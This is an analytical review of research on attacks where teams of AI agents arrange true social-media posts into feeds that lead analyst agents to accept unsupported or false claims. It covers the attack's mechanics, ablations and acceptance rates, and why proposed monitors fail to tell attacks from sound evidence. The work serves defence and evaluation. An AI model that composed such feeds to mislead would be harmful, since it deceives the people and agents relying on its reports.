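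Prior belief therefore explains only a small part of these models' acceptances. If the main experiment used the same 158 targets, the two experiments are more comparable than the paper makes them appear, although the later one read the verdicts from the model's answer probabilities and used several versions of the prompt.

The CoPHEME rumours still have no counterpart to the ordinary footage. The group built feeds of randomly chosen true posts from the same events, in chronological order, and matched them to the targets. But it used these feeds to test a monitor and reported how often the monitor raised an alarm, so we don't know how often an agent would have accepted the rumour from those posts. That rate could well be higher than the roughly 8% in the image study. The researchers invented the false claims about the videos, whereas the CoPHEME targets are rumours that people circulated during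 the events. Some of those rumours probably arose because the ordinary posts already suggested them.

### What produces the effect

Ablation tests on the *Charlie Hebdo* targets removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Acceptance was 77.0% with the full text procedure, 69.7% without the Editor's ordering of the posts, and 63.5% without the Director's feedback. It fell to 26.8% when a single agent did all the work from one prompt.

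In January, Hu and colleagues concluded from the last figure that effective manipulation comes from specialised agents working together. The November paper is more careful, noting that the prompts and the number of model calls also changed, so each comparison is between complete procedures. The single agent wrote its feed in one attempt, while the team drafted, criticised and revised. People usually write better after several rounds of criticism, so revision alone could account for some of the team's advantage. Isolating the effect of separate roles would require giving a single agent as many attempts and as much feedback as the team.

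The ablation also probably used only one reader model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, since the full procedure's figures for acceptance and high-confidence acceptance match that model's main results on this event to the decimal. Removing the ordering step led to a drop of only 7.3 points, which is modest given that the attack is named after film editing. Selecting the material and revising the account seem to matter more, though the Director's feedback covered both content and order.

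Hu and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the image study. On its aerospace videos, with GPT-5.6-luna as the reader, acceptance was 63.68% for the full team and 48.50% for a single agent. Removing one of the team's roles raised acceptance, so the full team was not the most misleading version. The percentages are consistent with 38 feeds for the team and 40 for the single agent, so the two figures do not cover exactly the same claims.

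The gap may have shrunk from about 50 points to 15 because images need less careful composition than text, or because the newer models in the image study can do in one attempt what GPT-4.1-mini needed several to do. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. Defenders should still assume that one person with a current model and one prompt could exceed the low text figure of 26.8%.

A further comparison covered every attempt to build a feed, including failures, and counted an attempt as successful only if the feed passed the independent audit. The full team succeeded in 54.44% of attempts and a single editor in 38.89%. A method that generated independent proposals succeeded in 40.00%, despite making more than four times as many model calls as the single editor, which is some evidence that extra attempts without feedback add little. The comparison does not isolate the effect of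 teamwork, because the team made about twice as many calls as the independent-proposal method.

### From composed feeds to real ones

Some of the text targets are unverified rumours, so the text rates measure how often agents accept claims without support, and not all of those claims are false. A few of the rumours may also have had support in the feeds. A later classifier check of the feeds for the 158 rumours flagged 6.3% of them, about ten feeds, as containing a post that would settle the claim by itself if accurate. An agent that accepted one of those claims may have been right to do so, although the classifier can make mistakes and ten feeds would not change the overall picture.

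The form of the question matters too. In the November paper's monitor experiments, the ordinary version of the final question allowed only "true" or "false". An analyst that concludes the posts suggest the claim without showing it has no accurate answer. "False" is the safer choice, because the question is whether the feed supports the claim, but some models that accepted the claim may have done so only because they couldn't choose "uncertain".

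The rate depends heavily on the particular set of feeds, which is a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues replaced the people, places and organisations in the CoPHEME evidence with fictional ones and recomposed all the feeds with the same configuration. Acceptance fell from 57.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 60.3% to 37.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 89.0% to 64.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Almost all of the fall in acceptance came from differences in the newly composed text, not from the models recognising the real events and drawing on what they remembered. Swapping only the names and leaving the rest of the text alone moved acceptance by about two points at most. Two sets of feeds from the same composer, built from evidence that differed only in its names, gave rates more than 20 points apart. The figure of about 70% describes one batch of feeds by GPT-4.1-mini, and another batch or composer could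 produce a quite different number. The image study gives the figure some support because it reached similar averages with other material and newer models, but it also changed everything else at once.

In both studies, the model judged a feed that contained only the composed sequence, which is the best case for an attacker. The January paper's formal model mixes the planted posts with ordinary ones, as a real search of X or Reddit would, but its experiments did not. The paper lists the absence of organic counter-narratives and of a platform's ranking algorithm among their limitations. The missing posts could matter a great deal, because an agent that had searched more widely might often have found one that settled the question. For a separate set of 223 successful attack feeds, the November paper recorded how the source material refuted the target claim. It contained an explicit contradiction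 in 85 cases and a later correction in 100, together 83% of the feeds. In the other 38, a reader had to work out from the record that the claim was false.

Nobody knows how often that would happen on a live platform, because no experiment in this literature has run on one. Every model read its feed in one session. The group's rates measure what happens after a composed feed reaches an agent intact. They do not include the chance that a platform removes some of the accounts, its ranking changes the order, or other people's posts appear in between. An estimate of the risk to a deployed assistant would have to multiply the acceptance rate by the probability that the feed arrives as the colluders intended, and nobody has measured that probability.

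## Whether reasoning, newer models or training protect the reading agent

On the text feeds, one model accepted 42.4% of the target claims and another accepted 91.5%. Given that gap, a developer will probably want to switch to a better model or give the current one more time to think. But Hu and colleagues argued in January that more thinking and stronger reasoning make agents easier to mislead, because they "overthink": a model that works harder at a set of fragments finds more ways to join them up.

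The idea is plausible, because an agent that tries to reconstruct the whole *Charlie Hebdo* attack has to place Merabet's death somewhere in the sequence. But an agent that reasons carefully might notice that the posts never state the order of events. Only experiments can show which happens more often, and the January evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

### Step-by-step prompts

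The most direct test used chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The group tried this on the *Charlie Hebdo* claims with two models of about seven billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on reasoning that the larger model had written. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.0% to 81.7% for the distilled model.

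The 77.0% figure looks like a mistake. In the January paper's main results, it is the rate for the 14B distilled model, and the 7B model's rate is 74.9%. Hu and colleagues used 74.9% in November, which raises the second gain from 4.7 points to 6.8 and strengthens the group's case.

The gains are still small for the number of runs. If this event has 35 claims, as the rounding of the published percentages suggests, each condition has about 175 runs, and the gains amount to about six and twelve runs. Even if every run were independent, chance could move such a difference by about nine percentage points in either direction. If the comparison instead covered all 265 claims, the margin would be a little over three points, and only the second gain would clearly exceed it. Neither paper reports a confidence interval. The distilled model had also already learned to reason at length without being prompted,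 so the instruction may not have changed its behaviour much.

### Distilled models

The comparison between model families is better evidence. The 7B distilled model accepted 79.2% of targets, compared with 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. At 14B, the rates were 76.8% and 71.9%, respectively. The 7B distilled model had the higher rate on all six events. The 14B distilled model had the higher rate on five, but a much lower rate on the small Putin event (36.7% compared with 69.0%).

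However, the two models in each pair differ in the whole last stage of their training, not only in how much they reason. Another experiment in the November paper helps separate the effects of reasoning and training. Hu and colleagues had six models read 223 misleading feeds with reasoning disabled, and took each verdict from the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" as its first word. The 7B distilled model leaned towards "true" on 91.5% of the feeds, compared with 70.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. At 14B the figures were 63.7% and 54.7%.

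The gap between the families was wider when neither model could reason before answering, so reasoning is unlikely to explain it. I would not rely on the exact sizes, because the 223 feeds cover only 37 claims and were chosen from those that had already fooled some other model. The smallest distilled model, at 1.5B, fits the pattern badly. It accepted 71.6% of targets in the main experiment but leaned towards "true" on only 32.7% of these feeds, so reasoning may matter more for very small models.

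### Larger and newer models in the text study

The proprietary models point the other way, as the January paper acknowledges.

| What changes along the row | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Size, GPT-4.1 | nano 85.5%, mini 72.7%, full model 65.9% |
| Size, GPT-4o | mini 83.1%, full model 77.4% |
| Generation, Claude Haiku | 3: 91.5%, 3.5: 76.7%, 4.5: 42.4% |
| Size, Qwen2.5 | 3B 55.4%, 7B 67.1%, 14B 71.9% |
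| Size, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 1.5B 71.6%, 7B 79.2%, 14B 76.8% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the divergence to developers' aims. They say developers of open-weight models emphasise causal reasoning without extensive safety guardrails, while proprietary models have those guardrails. The paper does not test this explanation, and I doubt it. I see no obvious reason why a guardrail that stops a model from helping with something dangerous would also help it notice a mistake about who died first.

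A simpler interpretation is that the table doesn't measure reasoning, because each row compares models of different sizes or generations, which also differ in many other ways. Size alone doesn't predict much either, since acceptance falls with size in the two GPT families but rises with size in Qwen2.5.

The fall in acceptance across the Claude Haiku generations is the most encouraging result in the table, but it did not hold on every event. On Germanwings, the acceptance rate was 63.6% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 61.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Haiku also had the lowest average stated confidence of the eight proprietary models on all six events. It may be better at identifying which claims the posts establish, or it may just be more reluctant to commit to an answer. The fourteen-model experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all of its targets were rumours, so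 an agent that rejected everything it read would have scored 0%, the safest possible result.

In November, Hu and colleagues made the narrower claim that asking these models to reason did not prevent unsupported conclusions, and that more reasoning need not improve judgement. The data support this claim, but they don't show that stronger reasoning causes the problem.

### Reasoning against an open persuader

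A different kind of experiment suggests that reasoning can protect an agent. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to talk one another out of correct answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After one model answered a question correctly, a second model argued for a fixed wrong option, and the first model answered again. Three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) have a thinking mode that can be turned on and off, so the researchers could compare the same model with and without reasoning.

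Turning thinking on lowered the rate of successful persuasion by 3.4 points on average when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its own thinking. For models without a thinking mode, telling them to think step by step helped slightly, which is the opposite of what happened with the *Charlie Hebdo* feeds.

On matters of opinion, the benefit of thinking depended on which model was the persuader. Zhao and colleagues measured how far a model moved towards the persuader's position, as a share of the distance it could have moved. With Qwen2.5-7B as the persuader, Hunyuan moved 0.87 of the way without thinking and 0.53 with it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the persuader, Hunyuan moved 0.79 in both modes.

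These results don't contradict the Liverpool ones, because the reader's situation is different. A model that has just answered a question correctly usually has some knowledge of the subject, and it can see that another participant is pushing a different answer. Thinking gives it a chance to compare that answer with what it knows. An analyst agent reading about an attack that happened this morning has only the posts to reason from, all of them true, and nobody in the feed argues for anything.

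In one example, written reasoning contributed to a wrong answer. The question asked which animal's influenza viruses had given rise to most pandemics. The persuader argued for "humans", because a virus must adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. The other model's reasoning shifted from where the viruses came from to what makes an outbreak a pandemic, and the model then gave the persuader's answer. The reasoning helped the model treat the argument as relevant to the question. One case doesn't show how common this is.

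The persuasion experiment has the same limitation as the text study. Every starting answer was correct, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent resistance may just be a tendency to stick with the first answer.

I tentatively think reasoning helps an agent much more when it can check a claim against something independent than when it has only the feed. None of these studies tested this directly. A good test would have one model read the same feeds with thinking on and off, including some feeds that do establish their claims.

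An agent's reasoning can also do harm when other agents read it. On the factual questions, adding the persuader's thinking to its message raised persuasion by 21 points on average. Much of this increase had little to do with the quality of the thinking. With Hunyuan persuading Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 46.3% without the thinking, 65.8% with it, and 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length in its place. Substituting another model's thinking on the same question cut the rate to 32.4%, so content matters when it conflicts with the message. A developer who turns on thinking for an analyst agent should therefore decide separately whether later agents can read it.

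### Where the 2026 models stand

Only the image study tested the newest models in this literature. Hu and colleagues gave six proprietary models the same 544 composed feeds and, for comparison, ordinary frames from the same videos.

| Model | Accepts false claim, ordinary frames in order | Accepts false claim, composed feed | Accepts it with confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.23% | 60.44% | 53.53% |
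| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.60% | 70.37% | 62.72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.68% | 66.14% | 40.18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.39% | 62.28% | 44.30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.66% | 48.57% | 17.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.10% | 63.75% | 29.67% |

The two Luna models come closest to a comparison across generations. The newer one made about a quarter as many errors on ordinary footage, but its acceptance rate on the composed feeds was only about four points lower. The study counts failed responses as non-acceptances, and these were more common for GPT-5.6 Luna. Without them, the drop is closer to eight points. High-confidence acceptance fell by more than 22 points, which is a real gain for a system that acts only on confident verdicts, though the newer model may just use the confidence scale differently.

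Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a clearer example. It had the lowest error rate of the six on ordinary footage but still accepted nearly two thirds of the false claims after reading the composed feeds. Claude Haiku 5.5 made more errors on ordinary footage but accepted clearly fewer false claims after reading the composed feeds. Across all twelve models in the study, including the open-weight ones, the two rates are almost unrelated. A developer therefore can't infer resistance to this attack from how well a model reads ordinary material, and would have to test the model on composed feeds.

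Size didn't help among the open-weight models either. The Qwen3-VL models accepted 77.43% at 4B, 76.25% at 8B and 79.04% at 32B. The InternVL3.5 models accepted 63.86% at 8B, 47.68% at 14B and 67.98% at 38B. The 14B model also had the highest error rate of all twelve models on ordinary footage, so its low figure on the composed feeds is weak evidence of good judgement.

The two studies can't show whether Claude Haiku got worse between version 4.5 (42.4%) and version 5.5 (48.57%), because one rate counts unsupported rumours and the other outright falsehoods. In addition, only the text analysts wrote a report before they saw the claim, the feeds differed, and no model took part in both main experiments. Running the 2026 models on the published text feeds would give a proper comparison, although the events in those feeds are more than ten years old and the models may know a good deal about them.

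### Training for resistance

If neither more thinking nor a newer model is enough, a developer could try to train the weakness out. In January, Hu and colleagues suggested adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training a model on misleadingly edited sequences so that it learns to resist them. They also suggested unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove a particular habit or the influence of particular data, without retraining it from scratch. Neither text paper tests these remedies on the attack.

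If every feed used in adversarial fine-tuning is misleading, the right answer is always "not established", and the easiest thing for the model to learn is to doubt everything. It might also learn to recognise the prose style of whichever model wrote the feeds. To prevent both, the training set needs feeds that read just like the misleading ones but do establish their claims.

The November paper describes a way to make such feeds. Hu and colleagues generated small artificial worlds, each with known facts and relations, so that a program can check whether the evidence establishes a claim. The same writing procedure can produce both supported and unsupported narratives. When Qwen2.5-7B read the supported ones, it accepted the claim 96.3% of the time if the claim needed one link and 96.8% if it needed several. These rates provide a baseline for checking whether training makes the model reject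 supported claims.

Training an agent to reject unsupported claims can lower its overall accuracy if it also rejects more supported ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training lowers an agent's acceptance rate from 70% to 20% for unsupported claims and from 97% to 70% for supported ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy rises from 63.5% to 75%. If only one claim in twenty is unsupported, as may be the case in use, accuracy falls from about 94% to about 71%, because the agent now rejects so many sound conclusions. A developer might still want the trained agent where one false report could do great harm, but would need both acceptance rates to decide, and tests on misleading feeds measure only the rate for unsupported claims.

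Models can also be prompted to be sceptical, without further training. Zhao and colleagues told models to look for misleading or irrelevant statements in the other participant's message, explain why these should not count, and rely on facts and their own knowledge. This made several models less likely to be persuaded of wrong answers on the MMLU questions, but they warn that it can also suppress useful changes of mind, and that a persuader who adapts may get round it. The instruction is also poorly suited to cognitive collusion, because the posts contain no false statements to find and the agent usually has no knowledge of its own about breaking news.

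Unlearning, which has been proposed partly as a way to erase false beliefs that the agent has taken in, would be relevant here only if the false conclusion later entered the model's training data. In the experiments, the agent read the feed within a single session, and reading it did not change the model's parameters, so starting a new session would remove the belief.

The other proposed use is to prune the reasoning patterns that make an agent vulnerable. But the pattern behind the Merabet mistake is close to the one an agent uses to correctly infer a plane's descent from several altitude readings. According to the November paper, unlearning would have to weaken whatever encourages unsupported inference while preserving factual knowledge and the ability to combine evidence. Nobody has shown that these can be separated inside a model.

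Any such training would also need testing on feeds composed after the training, preferably with a different model. Recomposing the text feeds alone lowered acceptance by more than 20 points, so an apparent gain of that size could simply reflect a weaker batch of feeds. The trained and untrained models would therefore have to read the same new feeds.

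## Influence and support: why a shift in belief does not reveal an attack

A developer who cannot make an analyst agent resist a composed feed might still be able to detect when such a feed is influencing it. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues suggested several ways to do this but tested none of them. A monitor could read the probabilities the agent gives to the target claim and to the true account after each post, and raise an alarm when they shift suddenly. It could look for posts that reduce the agent's uncertainty by an unusual amount. It could also inspect the model's internal states, or compare how several models respond to the same feed.

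They share the premise that misleading evidence moves a reader's belief differently from good evidence. According to the paper, normal updates should be gradual and adversarial ones abrupt. There is a simple reason to doubt this, and the group's own November experiments gave several more.

### Good evidence also causes jumps

A rational reader changes its mind in proportion to the strength of the evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on agents that make forecasts, writes the rule as

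logit b_T = logit b₀ + α(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T).

Here b₀ is the reader's initial belief in a claim, and b_T is its belief after T items of evidence. The logit of b is the logarithm of the odds, ln[b/(1 − b)]. Each λ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that item if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The factor α scales the total, and when α = 1 the rule is Bayes' theorem.

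Suppose an agent gives a claim a 10% probability (the numbers here are invented). It then reads a police statement that would be 50 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, so its belief should rise to 85% in one step. Another agent also starts at 10% and reads seven posts that are only suggestive, but it wrongly treats each one as doubling the odds. Its belief climbs to 93%, though no single post adds more than 17 percentage points. An alarm for sudden jumps would go off at the police statement but not at any of the seven posts.

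The monitor would need an estimate of how large each jump should be, and simply asking a model for one is unreliable. When the forecasting researchers asked for the log-ratio directly in one call, they got inflated weights that often had the wrong sign.

### Belief margin, belief pull and response dispersion

For the November experiments, Hu and colleagues needed a finer measure than a verdict. They used p, the probability that the first word of the model's answer is "true". The belief margin after reading some text X is the log-odds of that probability:

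m(X) = ln[p(X) / (1 − p(X))].

The margin is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A margin of 0 means a probability of 50%, a margin of 3 about 95%, and a margin of −3 about 5%.

The belief pull of a post is the change in margin when the model reads that post alone instead of nothing:

δᵢ = m(post i alone) − m(no posts).

Response dispersion is the standard deviation of the pulls across a feed of n posts, where δ̄ is their average:

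u(F) = √[Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)² / (n − 1)].

Here is an invented example for the claim that Ahmed Merabet was the first to die in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack.

| What the model reads | Probability of "true" | Margin | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | −3 | |
| The attack has begun | 5% | −3 | 0 |
| Merabet confronted the gunmen | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| A hashtag with his name is spreading | 5% | −3 | 0 |
| Merabet is dead | 12% | −2 | 1 |

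The average pull is 1, and the pulls differ from it by −1, 2, −1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6, which gives a dispersion of √(6/3), or about 1.41.

If the second post were instead a police statement that Merabet died first, and a cautious model also moved to 50% on reading it, the dispersion would still be 1.41, even though an accurate police statement would settle the matter and the original post would not. Dispersion also does not measure how the posts work together, because the model reads each one alone, so shuffling the feed would not change it.

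### Attack feeds and ordinary reports

The six Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models that read the 223 misleading feeds also read 464 feeds of ordinary reports from the same events. Hu and colleagues ranked the feeds within each model and averaged the ranks across models. On this averaged ranking, dispersion separated attack feeds from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with only 0.55 for belief in the claim after reading the whole feed.

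The last two columns of the table cover the attack feeds whose claims the source record directly contradicts and the attack feeds whose claims a reader has to infer are false.

| Model | Full-feed belief | Dispersion | Dispersion, explicit contradiction (85 feeds) | Dispersion, inference alone (38 feeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
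| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

A developer who monitored with one model would get worse results than the pooled figure suggests, because single models average about 0.66. In five of the six models, dispersion was also weaker when the record contained no explicit contradiction. A defender most needs a detector in those cases, because a search for a contradicting report would find nothing. There are only 38 feeds, though, and each figure in the last column is very uncertain.

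Full-feed belief had an AUROC of about 0.5 or lower for four of the six models, even though the researchers had kept only attack feeds that had already fooled another model, which should have given it an advantage. With the smallest DeepSeek model, ordinary feeds tended to produce stronger belief than attack feeds. Because of this selection, neither AUROC covers failed attacks, which a deployed monitor would also encounter.

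An AUROC of 0.72 is too low for a good alarm, but it might still be a useful clue if it reflected deception. However, the two sets of feeds also differ in other ways. A team of model agents composed the attack feeds around a claim, and nobody did that with the ordinary reports.

### Deleting and transplanting the strongest post

Before dealing with that problem, Hu and colleagues checked whether belief pull reflects a post's influence in a full feed, since a post that sways a model when read alone might make no difference among others. For each model and attack feed, they deleted the post with the highest pull, reran the model on the remaining posts, and compared the result with deleting a different post at random.

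Deleting the strongest post lowered the belief margin by 2.73 nats more than random deletion did, with a 95% interval from 2.26 to 3.30. A fall of 2.73 nats takes a belief of 95% to about 55%, and one of 60% to about 9%. The extra fall varied widely between models. It was 7.71 nats for Qwen2.5-14B but only 0.08 for the smallest DeepSeek model, and without Qwen2.5-14B the average would be about 1.7. Deleting the strongest post lowered the margin more than random deletion did in all six models, so a post's effect in isolation helps to predict its effect in context.

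Deleting the strongest post changed the verdict from "true" to "false" on 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for random deletion. These percentages include feeds that had never persuaded the model. On average, the models leaned towards "true" on about 60% of the feeds, so deleting the strongest post reversed roughly a quarter of the "true" verdicts. In the other cases, the remaining posts were enough to keep the verdict at "true".

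Automatic deletion would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would leave most of the unsupported verdicts unchanged and, on an honest feed, remove the best evidence.

The researchers then inserted the strongest posts into 349 ordinary feeds from the same events. Belief rose by an average of 0.08 nats (95% interval −0.04 to 0.20), enough to move a belief from 50% to 52%. It clearly rose in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and clearly fell in another, DeepSeek-R1-7B. Dispersion rose in all six models. A dispersion alarm would have been more likely to go off, even though the feeds were on average hardly more persuasive.

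Hu and colleagues conclude that a post's influence depends on the narrative around it. That may well be right, but another possible explanation is that many of the inserted posts were irrelevant to the target claim. The 349 feeds cover 251 targets, while the attack feeds cover 37, so most of the inserted posts apparently came from an attack on some other claim. A post that hints at who died first would not obviously change a model's belief about anything else.

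### Synthetic worlds

To test whether dispersion is related to deception, the group used its artificial worlds, where a program can check support exactly. Each world is a network of entities joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow stands for a relation such as "happened before", "was necessary for", "is inside" or "has the role of", and each fragment of evidence states one or more of these relations.

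A claim relates two entities, x and y. It is true if a path of arrows leads from x to y somewhere in the world. The evidence E establishes it if the fragments themselves state a complete path:

E ⊨ h(x, y) exactly when x ⇝ y in the arrows that E states.

Suppose one fragment says that the alarm came before the lockdown, and another says that the lockdown came before the arrest. Together they establish that the alarm came before the arrest. If the second fragment instead says that the *alarm* came before the arrest, the two fragments don't establish whether the lockdown or the arrest came first. A feed that mentions the lockdown and then the arrest will still suggest that the lockdown came first.

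The fragments describe only arrows that exist in the world, so no selection of fragments can establish a false claim. Real reports are much messier, but the path test gives a definite answer for each claim, which the Twitter events could not provide.

Eight models (the original six plus Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) read feeds from these worlds. Some feeds were bare statements averaging 46 characters. Others were narratives, in posts of about 250 characters, written by the same team of Writer, Editor and Director that produces the attacks. The fragments behind a feed could be a random sample of the relevant ones or a set that a fixed scoring program had picked for the target. For a complete attack, the team instead searched all the evidence itself.

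| Feeds compared, with the first as the positive class | Dispersion AUROC, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| Complete attacks, bare random fragments | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Complete attacks, narratives from random fragments | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Complete attacks, narratives from picked fragments | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Bare picked fragments, bare random fragments | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Narratives from picked fragments, narratives from random fragments | 0.44 to 0.57 |

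Dispersion's strong result in the top row must mostly reflect the length and style of the posts, because attacks look much the same on this measure as narratives that the team wrote from random fragments. A detector based on that result would detect long posts. The same difference in length and style may account for part of the 0.72 in the natural feeds.

The fragments fail to establish the target in every comparison in the table. These comparisons show that dispersion does not reveal whether somebody chose the evidence to mislead. To test whether dispersion varies with how well the fragments support the target, Hu and colleagues had the same team write 48 narratives whose fragments did contain a complete path, and gave them to three models.

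Qwen3-8B had higher dispersion on the supported narratives than on the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.28 for distinguishing attacks from supported feeds. The AUROC was 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B. The group also tried an alarm threshold, set so that one in ten feeds of bare fragments would exceed it. The threshold flagged 81% of the supported narratives and 73% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B, 100% and 96% with Qwen2.5-7B, and all of both with Qwen3-8B. It therefore flagged attacks no more often than supported narratives with any of the three models. The models were right to accept nearly all of the supported claims, but the alarm would have prompted them to reconsider.

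Moving the threshold would not help much with AUROCs like these. Reversing the rule, so that *low* dispersion raises the alarm, would work moderately well for Qwen3-8B but would not help with Llama-3.1-8B. It would also fail on the Twitter feeds, where attacks had higher dispersion.

This last test is small, with 48 feeds (the generation budget ran out) and three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models might respond differently. But a detector that flags most sound narratives has failed. It fails because dispersion measures how unevenly the posts influence the model, and a post that supplies a missing link should influence the model more than one that gives background. Both good evidence and a well-chosen hint can therefore produce uneven influence.

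### Uncertainty and entropy

The proposal to look for posts that sharply reduce uncertainty has the same problem. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0.69 nats when the model is at 50% and 0.20 nats at 95%. A post that moves the model from 50% to 95% therefore lowers entropy by 0.49 nats, whether it is an official announcement or a suggestive aside.

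Entropy usually falls when a model receives good evidence. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) found that, on questions whose answers depend on the context a model receives, models answered more accurately when the context resolved more of their uncertainty.

The nearest test on misleading text comes from Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer about 5,000 questions, each with ten Wikipedia passages, using one passage at a time. A passage counted as misleading only if two other models agreed. The average entropy of the first word-piece of the answer was 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for the rest. The difference is in the direction the January proposal predicts, but it is small. Keeping whichever answer had the lowest entropy gave better answers on average than taking the search engine's top passage, but it selected a misleading passage 30.3%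 of the time, slightly more often than choosing at random (28.9%).

The researchers then trained a short fixed text, inserted between the passage and the question, to raise the model's entropy specifically on misleading passages. This cut the rate to 26.0%. A similar text might make an analyst agent less certain after reading a composed feed, but nobody has tried this. Also, unlike posts in a cognitive collusion attack, the misleading passages in *LODESTAR* contain a false fact.

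Hu and colleagues cited a more elaborate measure called semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it confidently each time. An analyst that infers the same missing link in all five runs would also appear certain.

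### Internal states and other models

Reading a model's internal states is more promising. In the TruthfulQA test, probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. Breaking news is harder because details such as the order of deaths in this morning's attack are not in the model's training data, while the correct answer to a common misconception may well be. A probe could show that the agent now treats the target claim as true, but a successful attack on the agent and a sound report would both produce that result.

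A probe's reading may also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes affected matters under discussion much more than general knowledge. A probe calibrated on isolated statements could therefore be least reliable on the claim that a feed is about.

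Other detectors look for signs of undue influence from particular documents. *When Context Bites* (2026) describes attention collapse, in which a model concentrates its attention on poisoned documents at the expense of genuine ones. The detector it proposes, D-SCAN, can spot attempted attacks even when they fail. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that searches for words that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly affect the answer. The researchers recommend the method only for first-stage screening, since false alarms outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

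Both methods were designed for poisoned documents that push a specific answer, and neither paper reports a test on arranged true posts. The word-based method depends on the target answer recurring, but a composed feed may never state the target. A recurring important word is also weak evidence of an attack, since Merabet's name would appear throughout an honest feed about his death. Attention could concentrate on the strongest post in a composed feed, but decisive evidence might have the same effect, so a fair test would have to include supported feeds.

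The last monitoring idea in the January paper was to have several models read the same feed, because manipulation might make them agree unnaturally closely. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead uses disagreement as the warning sign. A second model reads the first one's answer, and the more surprising the answer is to the second model, the more likely it is to be wrong. If disagreement signals error, close agreement is normally a good sign, so an alarm triggered by agreement would have to distinguish shared deception from shared knowledge.

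The existing acceptance rates don't support the theory. Models accepted supported claims in the synthetic worlds at least 96% of the time, while most models accepted the Twitter rumours 65% to 92% of the time. Agreement was therefore probably closer on the sound narratives. These figures come from different experiments with different models, so only a comparison on matched feeds could settle the question.

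### Following belief post by post

The experiments on dispersion do not directly test the first January proposal, because the models read either single posts in isolation or the whole feed at once. The results therefore don't show how belief builds up as posts arrive. No published test has tracked an agent's beliefs post by post through a montage feed. But several studies have tracked models as they received honest evidence, and the models did not reliably update their beliefs smoothly.

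In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models a series of coin flips and recorded the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. If a reader starts with no idea of the coin's bias, the correct estimate after t flips with n heads is (1 + n)/(2 + t), so three heads in four flips gives 4/6, or 67%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0% or 100%. An alarm for abrupt shifts in belief would therefore be prone to go off when a large model reads ordinary data. Presenting the same flips in one message instead of one at a time also changed the estimates, especially in small models, so a monitor that interrupts the agent after every post could alter the beliefs it measures.

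Order effects and uneven changes in belief also occur with other honest data. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models estimated an unknown quantity from a growing set of observations. Their confidence dipped and then recovered. The order of the observations affected when this happened and could also affect the final estimate. A standard statistical method reached the same final state in any order.

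A gradual shift in belief also doesn't show that nothing is wrong. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's beliefs shifted substantially in debates and under persuasion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's were more prone to drift slowly while it read and did research.

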